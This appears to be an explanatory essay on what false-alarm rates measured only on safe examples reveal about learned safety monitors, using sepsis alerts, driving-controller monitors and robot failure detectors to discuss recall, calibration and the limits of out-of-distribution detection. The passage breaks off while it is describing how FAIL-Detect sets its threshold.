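# What False-Alarm Rates Measured Only on Safe Examples Show about Learned Safety Monitors

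## What a false-alarm rate measures and why it is often the only figure

A safety monitor watches a machine, a patient or a piece of software, and raises an alarm or intervenes when it detects signs of danger. Smoke detectors and hospital heart monitors are examples. A monitor is "learned" if engineers fitted its behaviour to recorded data instead of writing its rules themselves. Learned monitors now watch for infections in hospital patients, pedestrians that a car's vision software has missed, and harmful actions by AI systems.

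Testing whether such a monitor works means trying it on examples. A safe example is a recorded action, run, input or period known to involve no danger, and a dangerous example is one known to involve danger. Ordinary operation produces thousands of safe examples, but dangerous ones are scarce, so many evaluations use only safe examples and report how often the monitor raised an alarm on them. It isn't obvious how much anyone can conclude from a low rate, though it sounds reassuring.

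### One alarm, four outcomes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, a learned monitor inside the electronic records of many American hospitals, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations running 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

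Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, with the threshold at 25. The model was in shadow operation, running in normal service with its output hidden from staff, so the alarms could not affect what happened to patients. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays. The alarm gave advance warning in 650 of them but not in the other 399. The model raised no alarm in 87.6% of stays without sepsis, and the counts in the second row below are calculated from that figure.

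| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (dangerous) | 650 | 399 | 1,049 |
| No sepsis (safe) | about 3,832 | about 27,070 | 30,902 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe examples on which the monitor alarms, here 3,832 out of 30,902, or 12.4%. Recall is the share of dangerous examples on which it alarms, here 650 out of 1,049, or 62%. The miss rate is the remaining 38%. (Medical papers call recall "sensitivity", and instead of the false-alarm rate they usually report "specificity", which is one minus that rate.) Prevalence is the share of all examples that are dangerous, here 3.3%. Positive predictive value is the probability that an alarm is true, here 650 out of 4,482, or 14.5%.

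People often confuse the first and last of these rates. About six of these alarms were false for every true one, even though the false-alarm rate was only 12%, because safe stays outnumbered septic ones by 29 to 1. Differences in prevalence can even reverse a comparison between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 12% at Oregon Health & Science University and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Oregon's alarms were still more likely to be correct, with a positive predictive value of 26% against 20%, because sepsis was over three times as common there.

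The positive predictive value also depends on what counts as an example. The table counts whole hospital stays. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

Without the top row, the false-alarm rate can still be calculated from the 3,832 false alarms and the 27,070 quiet stays, and it is still 12.4%. Recall and the miss rate can't be calculated, since both need the 650 and the 399. Nor can prevalence, which needs a count of the dangerous stays, or positive predictive value, which needs a count of the true alarms. The remaining row would be the same whether the alarm caught all 1,049 cases of sepsis or none.

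The study by Wong and colleagues shows how weakly the false-alarm rate can be related to recall. The researchers set the threshold at each of four health systems so that recall was 60%, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 4% to 17%. A reader who saw only the false-alarm rates would probably have ranked the four installations, even though their recall was the same.

The extreme case is a monitor that never alarms. On the Boston stays, it would raise zero false alarms out of 30,902, far fewer than the real model, and classify 96.7% of all stays correctly, but it would miss every case of sepsis. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, call this the null monitor and use it as the baseline for their measurements. A test on safe examples alone can never rank any monitor above it. The same test does expose a monitor that alarms at everything,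 which has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Why the dangerous row is missing

The simplest reason a false-alarm rate is often the only figure is that the events safety monitors watch for are rare. Sepsis, at one stay in thirty, is relatively common among them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a patient after an alarm would answer that patient's next alarm faster, but the recordings held too few alarms of that kind for them to check.

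Testers are often not allowed to create a danger on purpose to see whether a monitor detects it. No ethics board will let a researcher give patients sepsis to test an alarm, and no carmaker will send pedestrians out in front of a moving car. The usual substitute is staged danger, a dangerous condition that testers produce under control, imitate or simulate. This works if the testers know which dangers to stage. Guerin and colleagues, for example, tested a monitor for a car's pedestrian detector entirely in a driving simulator, where they degraded the camera images with smoke, sun flare, rain and nine other disturbances.

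Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported trouble finding suitable conditions for a monitor to check. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that engineers turn to machine learning for open, changing environments such as city traffic, which are hard to analyze systematically. If engineers could list every way a street scene can become dangerous, they could write a good part of the monitor as ordinary rules.

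Even a study that includes unsafe examples can miss some of them. The sepsis label in the study by Wong and colleagues depends on a clinician ordering cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as a safe example. That study also excluded septic patients who had no blood count in the first hour, because the developer advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. In Boston, Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 stays in which the first score arrived only as sepsis set in. There are reasons to exclude those stays, but counting them as misses would lower recall from 62% to about 56%.

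### What false alarms cost

The false-alarm rate still matters. A car that keeps braking when nothing is in the way makes little progress, and false alarms in a hospital take up the attention of the staff who have to answer them.

The second cost is called alarm fatigue. The international standard for medical alarms, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes it, associates alarm fatigue with a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. Bonafide and colleagues set out to measure it. The bedside monitors in their study were not learned monitors, and mostly just alarmed when a vital sign left a set range, but nurses face the same problem with both kinds. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to an intervention or consultation. By that standard, 87.1% of the alarms in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the general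 ward needed no action. They then timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond, and grouped the times by how many needless alarms the same patient's monitors had given in the previous two hours (under 30, 30 to 79, or 80 and more). Response times rose from each group to the next, both in intensive care and on the ward.

That pattern may arise because nurses can't keep up with the alarms, or because patients who set off many alarms also tend to need more care, which adds to the workload. The sample was too small to separate the two explanations. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016), which had several of the same authors, found only one other study that related alarm load to response time. Nurses in that study responded more slowly to the patients with the most alarms (about 58 seconds against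 42 to 45), but the researchers found no link with false alarms as such. Counting only false alarms misses many pointless ones. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, three quarters of the alarms described the patient's state correctly, but more than four fifths of those required no action. The total number of pointless interruptions may matter more than the number of false alarms.

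Besides slowing down, some staff silence or ignore alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to this. It also describes a patient who died of breathing trouble that nobody noticed, after staff turned the alarms off following surgery and did not turn them back on. Once its alarms are off, a monitor is equivalent to the null monitor, whatever its recall was in testing.

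Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the sepsis alarm and measured, roughly, the chance that a patient about to develop sepsis has a higher score than one who is not, where 0.5 is a coin toss. That chance fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Their likely explanation is that patients who will become septic tend to set off alarms too early, and the resulting mute then covers the hours when a warning would have been useful. False alarms can therefore lead to misses, so a low false-alarm rate protects whatever recall the monitor has.

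### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues put the benefit and the cost of a monitor into one scheme. They had in mind monitors that watch a perception model, such as a pedestrian detector, and step in when its output is wrong. For every situation the system may meet, they add up how safe the future is from that point on, and separately how much of its mission the system completes. Each measure is an average of differences over all situations, weighted by how likely each one is in use:

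- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it.
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect perception model − safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. Because this total doesn't depend on the monitor, any reduction in residual hazard raises safety gain by the same amount.

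In practice, evaluators cannot compute the whole future, so they need a simpler scoring rule. The simplest subtracts one safety point for each danger without an alarm and one mission-progress point for each alarm without a danger. Under this rule, the three measures become the familiar rates, scaled by prevalence. The table below applies the rule to the Boston stays, using a septic stay in place of a perception error.

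| Measure | Under the simple rule | Sepsis alarm | Null monitor | Known from safe examples alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | prevalence × recall | 2.0% | 0% | No |
| Residual hazard | prevalence × miss rate | 1.2% | 3.3% | No |
| Availability cost | (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate | 12.0% | 0% | Nearly |

The false-alarm rate does not fully determine the loss of availability, which also depends on how common danger is. When danger is rare, this correction is small. Here, the false-alarm rate alone would have given an estimate of 12.4%.

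The simple rule has a weakness, though, that affects even the measure that safe examples can inform. In the simulated pedestrian test, Guerin and colleagues first scored the monitor frame by frame. It caught about three quarters of the frames in which the detector was wrong, at an availability cost of 0.065. Then they scored whole drives by whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept moving. By that measure, the monitor prevented half of the accidents at an availability cost of 0.8. Because one needless stop ended the drive, even a modest rate per frame meant that the car hardly drove. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, which come from 53 simulated drives with about eight accidents, under a rule that no car could move again after braking. But the difference between per-frame and per-drive results is real, and anyone who tests a monitor only on safe examples has to state which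 one they are reporting.

False alarms can also directly reduce safety. The same researchers tested a monitor for drones that have lost their position and must pick a landing spot from a camera image. The monitor takes a second, sharper look at each candidate spot and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. It did very well on individual candidates, with a safety gain of 0.805, but the gain was only 0.108 when measured by where the drone came down, and it was negative on some images. If the monitor rejects the only good spot, the drone cuts its motors and drifts down by parachute from wherever it is. Here safe examples do provide information about safety gain, but only about the safety that the monitor takes away.

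Later work has kept the scheme. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses it for a learned driving monitor, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to camera-based landing. In the landing study, a full set of monitors correctly rejected about half of the error sources at an availability cost of about 0.3. Both evaluations needed examples in which the perception model was known to be wrong.

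### The inference under test

Figures like these are used in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a small assurance case for the sepsis alarm, the claim might be that the alarm is acceptably safe as an extra prompt on wards where nurses already check patients regularly. The argument would be that the alarm warns of a good share of sepsis cases early enough to treat them, that nurses will respond because it doesn't sound too often, and that the regular checks remain in place for the cases it misses. The evidence would be the recall of 62%, the median warning time of two hours, the false-alarm rate of 12.4%, and a record showing that the checks take place.

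Each step in that case has some evidence, though someone could fairly question, for instance, whether nurses will keep responding when six out of seven alarms are false. Without the septic stays, recall and warning time can't be measured, and only the false-alarm rate is left to support a claim about catching sepsis. That rate is evidence for the step about nurses but not for the step before it. The case then has to rely on an inference that may go unstated, that a monitor with few false alarms is a good monitor.

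## What safe examples alone imply about recall and calibration

Concluding that a monitor is good because it raises few false alarms requires an extra assumption. An evaluator might assume that the monitor at least beats chance, or go further and trust the probabilities it states. The implications of either assumption can be calculated by hand, and the result usually depends much more on the assumption than on the safe examples.

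### Recall with no dangerous examples

A 95% confidence interval for a rate is, roughly, the range of values the data don't rule out. Suppose a monitor alarms on 4 of 1,000 safe examples. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, it would almost certainly have alarmed far more often, so the data rule out 5%, and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 1%. The same 1,000 examples rule out no value of recall, because none of them was dangerous, so the interval for recall runs from 0 to 1. Testing a million safe examples would greatly narrow the interval for the false-alarm rate but would not change the one for recall.

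A mild assumption we could add is that the monitor does no worse than chance, which means only that its recall is at least as high as its false-alarm rate. A monitor that ignores its input and alarms at random on a share *a* of all examples has a false-alarm rate and a recall of *a*, because safe and dangerous examples are equally likely to set it off. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the false-alarm rate improves. Under this assumption, the sepsis alarm, with its false-alarm rate of 12.4%, would have a recall of at least 12.4%, but a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be guaranteed a recall of only 0.4%.

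Statisticians have the same problem under other names. A statistical test decides whether to reject a starting assumption, the null hypothesis. The test's size is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when some stated alternative is true. If the null hypothesis is "this example is safe", size is the false-alarm rate and power is recall, a translation that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use for monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. Anyone can work out the size from the null hypothesis alone, but power has no value until someone says what the alternative is. (Conformal prediction, a way of setting a monitor's threshold from past examples, bounds size when the past examples are safe ones, and leaves power open.)

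A monitor can even do worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues describe image models that estimate how likely a picture is, given the pictures they were trained on. One model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. A monitor that alarms on unlikely pictures would then alarm more often on clothing than on digits, so its recall for digits would be below its false-alarm rate.

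### How many examples each claim needs

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms on 300 safe examples with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If a monitor raises none on 300 safe examples, we can therefore be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. More generally, zero alarms on *n* safe examples gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate.

The arithmetic for recall is the same, with misses in place of false alarms. A monitor with 90% recall would catch all of *n* dangers with probability 0.9^*n*. This is 5.2% for 28 dangers and 4.7% for 29, so a monitor must catch every danger in a test of at least 29 to support a claim of 90% recall at 95% confidence without any misses. A claim of 99% recall requires at least 299 dangers, again with no misses.

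| Dangerous examples, all caught | Lowest recall not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the monitor misses one dangerous example, the 90% claim requires 46 dangerous examples instead of 29, and the 99% claim requires 473 instead of 299. All these figures assume that the examples are independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one empty street are closer to one safe example than to 300, and staging the same danger 29 times has a similar problem.

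Even a few dangerous examples are informative. If the monitor catches all ten of ten, that rules out every recall below 74%, which no number of safe examples could do. But dangerous examples take a lot of work to collect. If one example in a thousand is dangerous, an evaluator who waits for them to turn up has to go through about 29,000 examples to find 29, and about 300,000 to find 299. Someone also has to check the examples the monitor did not flag, because the misses are among them.

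### Working back from the total alarm rate

An operator may still be able to calculate recall by combining the false-alarm rate with how often the monitor alarms in service and how common danger is. Alarms are easy to count, and other records, such as accident statistics, may show how common danger is.

Take a million examples from normal use, with a prevalence *p* of 0.001, so that 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 are safe. Suppose that the monitor alarms on a share *q* of 0.0048, or 4,800 examples, and that tests on safe examples gave a false-alarm rate of 0.004. The safe examples should then account for 999,000 × 0.004 = 3,996 alarms. The other 804 must have come from the 1,000 dangerous examples, so recall is about 80%. As a formula:

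recall = (*q* − (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate) / *p*

The formula is exact, but it subtracts one large number from another to find a small one. If the false-alarm rate rises by a tenth, from 0.40% to 0.44%, the safe examples account for 4,396 alarms, leaving 404 true ones, and recall drops to about 40%. As the false-alarm rate goes from 0.38% to 0.48%, recall falls from 100% to zero.

A very large test could in principle measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to estimate recall. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points in this example requires knowing the false-alarm rate to within 0.0001, which takes about 1.5 million safe examples, even if *p* and *q* are exactly right. About 60 dangerous examples would measure recall directly with the same precision. A larger test also doesn't help if conditions differ between the test, where the false-alarm rate is measured, and service,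 where the total alarm rate is measured. A change of season or a new group of patients could easily change the false-alarm rate by a tenth.

Errors in prevalence also matter. If danger is twice as common as the records suggest, the same counts give a recall of 40%. If it is 20% less common, they give slightly more than 100%, which is impossible and at least shows that one of the figures is wrong.

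The same counts give the positive predictive value. In the first case 804 of the 4,800 alarms are true, or 17%, and in the second 404 are, or 8%. The general rule is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the number of dangerous examples for each safe one:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

Turing calls this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper published long after his death. He illustrates it with invented figures in which one man in five dies of heart failure, two-thirds of those men die in bed, and a quarter of the others do. The odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4. Learning that a man died in bed multiplies them by 8/3 (2/3 divided by 1/4), giving odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

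For the monitor, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the factor is 0.804/0.004, or 201. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.2, which is the same 17% probability as before. Since recall can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/0.004, or 250, and the positive predictive value can't exceed 20%. We can therefore establish from a false-alarm rate and a known prevalence that most alarms will be false, but not that any will be true.

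If staff investigate each alarm and record which were true, recall can be calculated without using the false-alarm rate, as the positive predictive value times *q*, divided by *p*. This estimate is less sensitive to error. A relative error of 10% in the positive predictive value changes recall by 10%, from 80% to 72% or 88%, instead of halving it. The method does use dangerous examples, the ones the monitor caught. It still needs a prevalence from another source, because missed dangers don't appear in a log of alarms.

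### Dangers hidden among the safe examples

So far we have assumed that every example labeled safe really was safe. In practice, people usually call a period safe because nobody noticed anything wrong, so they mislabel some dangerous cases as safe, such as the untreated sepsis cases in the study by Wong and colleagues.

Suppose that people notice only half of the 1,000 dangers in the million examples above, and that the other 500 are labelled safe. If the monitor catches 80% of dangers of either kind, it alarms on about 400 of the hidden ones, and the evaluator counts those correct alarms as false. The measured false-alarm rate rises from 0.0040 to 0.0044. This is the same increase of a tenth as before, so the formula again gives a recall of 40% when the true figure is 80%. Mislabelling one example in two thousand is therefore enough to halve the estimated recall. In the extreme case, where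 an evaluator treats all of normal operation as safe, the measured false-alarm rate is *q*, and the formula gives a recall of *q* too, or 0.48%, as if the monitor alarmed at random.

That calculation assumes the prevalence of 0.001 came from a source that counts the hidden dangers. If it came from the same incomplete labels, the evaluator would use 0.0005. The two mistakes would then cancel, and the formula would give the recall for noticed dangers, which is still 80%.

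But the hidden dangers may be harder to detect, since whatever hid them from people may also hide them from the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 400 of the 500 noticed dangers and none of the 500 hidden ones. Its true recall is 40%, but an evaluator using the incomplete labels calculates 80%. The hidden dangers set off no alarms, so they hardly affect the measured false-alarm rate. The same mislabelling can therefore halve or double the estimate, depending on what is hidden, and an evaluator can't tell which has happened from the safe examples.

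### If the stated probabilities were right

Many learned monitors estimate the probability that an example is dangerous and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Such a monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often danger occurs. For example, 20% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 20% should be dangerous. If an evaluator could assume that a monitor was calibrated, they could calculate its recall from safe examples alone.

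Among 100 examples with a stated probability of 20%, a calibrated monitor has 20 dangerous ones and 80 safe ones, or a quarter of a dangerous example for each safe one. In general, if the stated probability is *s*, there are *s*/(1 − *s*) dangerous examples for each safe one. An evaluator can therefore go through the safe examples, add up *s*/(1 − *s*), and get the number of dangerous examples that must accompany them in use. The sum leaves out only the dangers to which the monitor gives a probability of exactly 1, because no safe examples share that score. The sum can't exceed the true number of dangers, and dividing both by the number of safe examples gives the rule:

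mean of *s*/(1 − *s*) over safe examples ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the monitor never states a probability of exactly 1, the two sides are equal.

For example, an evaluator might test a monitor on 100,000 safe examples in a setting with 1,000 dangers for every 100,000 safe examples, so the prior odds of danger are 0.01. On 99% of the safe examples, the monitor gives odds of 0.002 (a probability of about 0.2%). On the other 1%, it gives odds of 0.802 (about 45%) and raises an alarm. The mean odds are 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.802 = 0.01, which equals the prior odds, as the rule requires. The 99,000 examples without alarms imply 198 dangers that the monitor misses, and the 1,000 false alarms imply 802 that it catches. The evaluator can therefore calculate a recall of about 80% without using any dangerous examples.

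The 80% figure comes entirely from assuming calibration. Suppose another monitor ignores its input and assigns the same two scores at random, giving the higher one to 1% of all examples. Its results on safe examples would be the same, and the mean would still be 0.01, but its recall would be 1%. Its probabilities would also be badly wrong, since about 1% of examples in both groups would be dangerous rather than the 0.2% and 45% its scores imply. Detecting this error would require dangerous examples.

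Safe examples can still show that a monitor is miscalibrated, though. If the monitor had given the higher score to 2% of the safe examples, the mean score would have been 0.018. That implies 1,800 dangers where only 1,000 exist, so at least some of the probabilities must be too high. This test requires knowing the prevalence, because the same scores would pass it in a setting with 1,800 dangers per 100,000 safe examples.

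This rule about safe examples restates an old theorem, that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. A Bayes factor, which Turing called the factor, is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024), in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, recount how the statistician I. J. Good credited Turing with this surprising result. The evidence points away from the false hypothesis most of the time, but rare misleading results with very large factors bring the average up to 1.

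The expected value of the Bayes factor is the sum, over all possible data, of P(data if false hypothesis) / P(data if true hypothesis) multiplied by the probability of seeing that data, P(data if true hypothesis). P(data if true hypothesis) cancels, leaving the sum of P(data if false hypothesis) over all possible data, which is 1.

On a safe example, the false hypothesis is "this is dangerous". By Bayes' rule, a calibrated monitor's odds equal the prior odds times a Bayes factor, so if the factors average 1, the monitor's odds average the prior odds. In the example above, the factors are 0.2 and 80.2, and 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 80.2 = 1. *B-B plot* (2026), on choosing between statistical models, gives a relationship that determines the Bayes factor's distribution under one hypothesis from its distribution under the other. This parallels the step from safe examples to recall.

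### Why even the refutation is shaky

Good suggested using Turing's theorem to check whether software computes Bayes factors correctly, and Sekulovski and colleagues developed a procedure for doing so. They simulate data under one hypothesis, average the Bayes factors in favour of the other, and check whether the average is 1. In one trial, they simulated 100,000 series of fair coin tosses and averaged the Bayes factors for a coin of unknown bias. For the longer series, the average seemed to settle at values other than 1, although the calculation was correct, because the outcomes that would have raised the average to 1 were too rare to occur often enough in the simulation.

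*Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) shows that the average of the Bayes factors can have infinite variance even though its expected value is correct. A check based on this average is least reliable when the two hypotheses overlap least, which in monitoring means when the monitor separates safe from dangerous examples well.

Suppose the monitor in the example instead gives one safe example in 100,000 odds of 800 and the rest odds of 0.002. The mean odds on safe examples are still 0.01, and if the monitor is calibrated, its recall is still 80%. But a test on 10,000 safe examples has a 90% chance of including none with odds of 800. The evaluator would then see a mean of 0.002 and might conclude that the monitor understates danger fivefold. A nearly useless monitor that gives odds of 0.002 to everything would produce the same results.

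Okada's remedy is to average the square root of the Bayes factor, because the square root always has finite variance. Its average under one hypothesis must equal the average of its inverse under the other. This works well for checking software, where anyone can simulate both hypotheses, but for a monitor the second average has to come from dangerous examples. The plain average of the Bayes factor is fragile, but an evaluator can know its target value without dangerous examples.

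A simpler check counts the safe examples that get high probabilities of being unsafe, instead of taking an average. Sekulovski and colleagues note that a Bayes factor of 100 or more in favour of the false hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of occurring. At prior odds of 0.01, a factor of 100 means even odds, so a calibrated monitor gives a probability of 50% or more to at most 1% of safe examples. If a monitor does so on 30 out of 1,000 independent safe examples, its probabilities are almost certainly too high, and a rare outcome missing from the sample can't explain the excess. The check can't detect a monitor whose probabilities are too low.

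### Recall depends on which dangers occur

Recall, which the calculations so far treat as a single number, is an average over the dangers that occur. A monitor may catch nearly all dangers of one kind and nearly none of another. Several mathematical results show the consequences of this variation for monitors that learn only from safe examples.

Most of them concern out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a system learned from. This differs from detecting danger, because an unfamiliar input may be safe and a familiar-looking one may be dangerous. But in both tasks, the designer has to tell two sources of inputs apart with plenty of examples from one and none from the other.

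Zhang and colleagues prove that every such detector has some source of unfamiliar inputs on which its recall equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than chance. This holds even for a detector built with perfect knowledge of the familiar inputs, because a detector reduces each input to a score. For example, if a crude detector scores street images only by their average brightness, and the dangerous scenes have the same distribution of brightness as the safe ones, it raises alarms on both equally often at any threshold. Real scores are far more elaborate, but as long as many different images share a score, someone can build a set of dangerous images with the same distribution of scores as the safe ones.

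The objection that nobody builds dangers this way has some force, because the proof shows that a bad case exists but gives no reason to think such cases are common. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute the failure with clothing and digits to errors in the fitted models, reasoning that no amount of sampling clothing would produce a digit. Still, the theorem does rule out claiming good recall without specifying which dangers the claim covers.

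Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether more data would help. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that detection isn't learnable without restrictions on the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If some inputs can come from either source, the best way to treat them depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

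Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection can be unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity, including ordinary neural networks. Any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, which may contain familiar inputs that nobody has sampled yet or unfamiliar ones. The examples are the same in both cases, so a detector can't use them to tell which is true.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. It is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough to represent almost any division of them. It is also learnable when only a limited number of familiar sources are possible and, for each, a single detector comes close to the best result on all the unfamiliar sources that might accompany it. They conclude that we should not expect one detection method to work everywhere.

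The main reply came from Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They thought the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. They disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that non-overlapping sources aren't enough to make detection learnable, even for detectors of unlimited complexity and even if the number of examples isn't fixed in advance. But they also show that modest further assumptions do make it learnable. One is that a gap of at least a known width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Another is that the sources don't overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly.

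Their method for the first case in effect accepts an input as familiar only if it lies within the known gap width of some familiar example, and raises an alarm on everything else. No unfamiliar input can lie that close, so recall is 100% from the start, and more examples only reduce false alarms. The guarantee of recall comes entirely from the assumed gap, which familiar examples can't confirm because its width depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are.

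*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still cites the impossibility results as established for settings without restrictions on the sources. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends a practical method, likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an input is under two distributions. The designer has to supply the second distribution, and therefore has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

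### When the system being watched improves

The mix of dangers also depends on the system that the monitor watches. Suppose a car's driving software creates 100 hazards over some distance, of which 80 are easy to detect and 20 are hard. The monitor catches 90% of the easy hazards and 30% of the hard ones, or 78 in all. Further training then teaches the software to avoid 60 of the easy hazards. The monitor now catches 24 of the remaining 40, so its recall has dropped from 78% to 60% even though the monitor itself has not changed.

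Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a learned driving controller at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 trips in varying traffic. Then they replayed the trips with a safety monitor that detected obstacles from laser range measurements and braked. The monitor wasn't learned and stayed the same throughout. For each version, they measured coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. Coverage is stricter than recall, because detecting an obstacle doesn't count if the monitor brakes too late to prevent the crash.

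The second and fifth versions were the two safest without a monitor. The table compares them in ordinary traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| | Ordinary traffic, version 2 | Ordinary traffic, version 5 | Twice the vehicles, version 2 | Twice the vehicles, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
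| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Version 5 was the better controller in both settings, but the monitor's coverage fell in both. In ordinary traffic, the loss of coverage cancelled the improvement. With twice as many vehicles, the loss outweighed it, and Version 5 crashed 18% more often than the weaker controller when both ran with the monitor. Removing easy hazards can't explain this by itself, because it would lower coverage without adding crashes. Version 5 must also have got into more situations where the monitor couldn't prevent a crash.

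The false-alarm rate went down slightly, so someone who tested the monitor only on safe driving would have seen a small improvement just as it became less effective. Someone who measured coverage once, with version 2, and used the same figure for version 5 would also have missed the decline. Averaged over all traffic levels, their prediction would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre, while the simulation produced 0.174.

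The car in this study crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the figures apply to real vehicles. They also left out crashes that false alarms might cause, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. But they prove that the effect can happen, so anyone making an assurance case can't just assume that it won't. They conclude that the controller and monitor should be tested together again each time the controller changes, which may be every few weeks for a learned controller.

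## Robot failure detectors whose thresholds are set on successful runs

A robot can learn a task by imitation, from recordings of people guiding a robot arm through it. The people usually succeed, so an engineer adding a monitor starts with many successes and no failures. Several research groups have built failure detectors from successes alone, using conformal prediction to limit the false-alarm rate. They then tested the detectors on robots that did fail, so their results show the recall they achieved at the guaranteed false-alarm rate.

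In this section, a safe example is a run in which the robot completes its task, and a dangerous example is one in which it fails. Because most of these failures, such as a badly folded towel, would hurt nobody, they are an imperfect stand-in for danger, but researchers can let them happen hundreds of times.

### How FAIL-Detect turns successes into a threshold

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns a score for how unusual the robot's situation is and then sets a threshold on that score.

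The robot's controller is a neural network that takes in camera images and the state of the arms, plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. FAIL-Detect computes a score each time. The researchers compared several scores, and these two did best:

- logpZO uses a network trained on observations from successful demonstrations. The network converts each observation into a set of numbers that look like standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to come out as unusually large numbers, and the score is the sum of their squares.
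- RND (random network distillation) uses a network with random weights that never change, and a copy that engineers train to match its output on successful demonstrations. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs and poor on unfamiliar ones, and the score is the size of the mismatch.

Both scores measure unfamiliarity, so they detect failures only if failing runs look less familiar than successful ones.

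What counts as a normal score changes during a task, so the threshold changes too. The researchers set it as follows:

1. They let the trained robot attempt the task, keep the successful runs, and split them into two groups.
2. At each time step, they average the scores of the runs in group A. This gives a curve of normal scores.
3. For each run in group B, they find the moment when its score rises furthest above the curve, and record the height.
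4. They choose a margin that is larger than, say, 95% of those heights. The threshold is the curve plus the margin.

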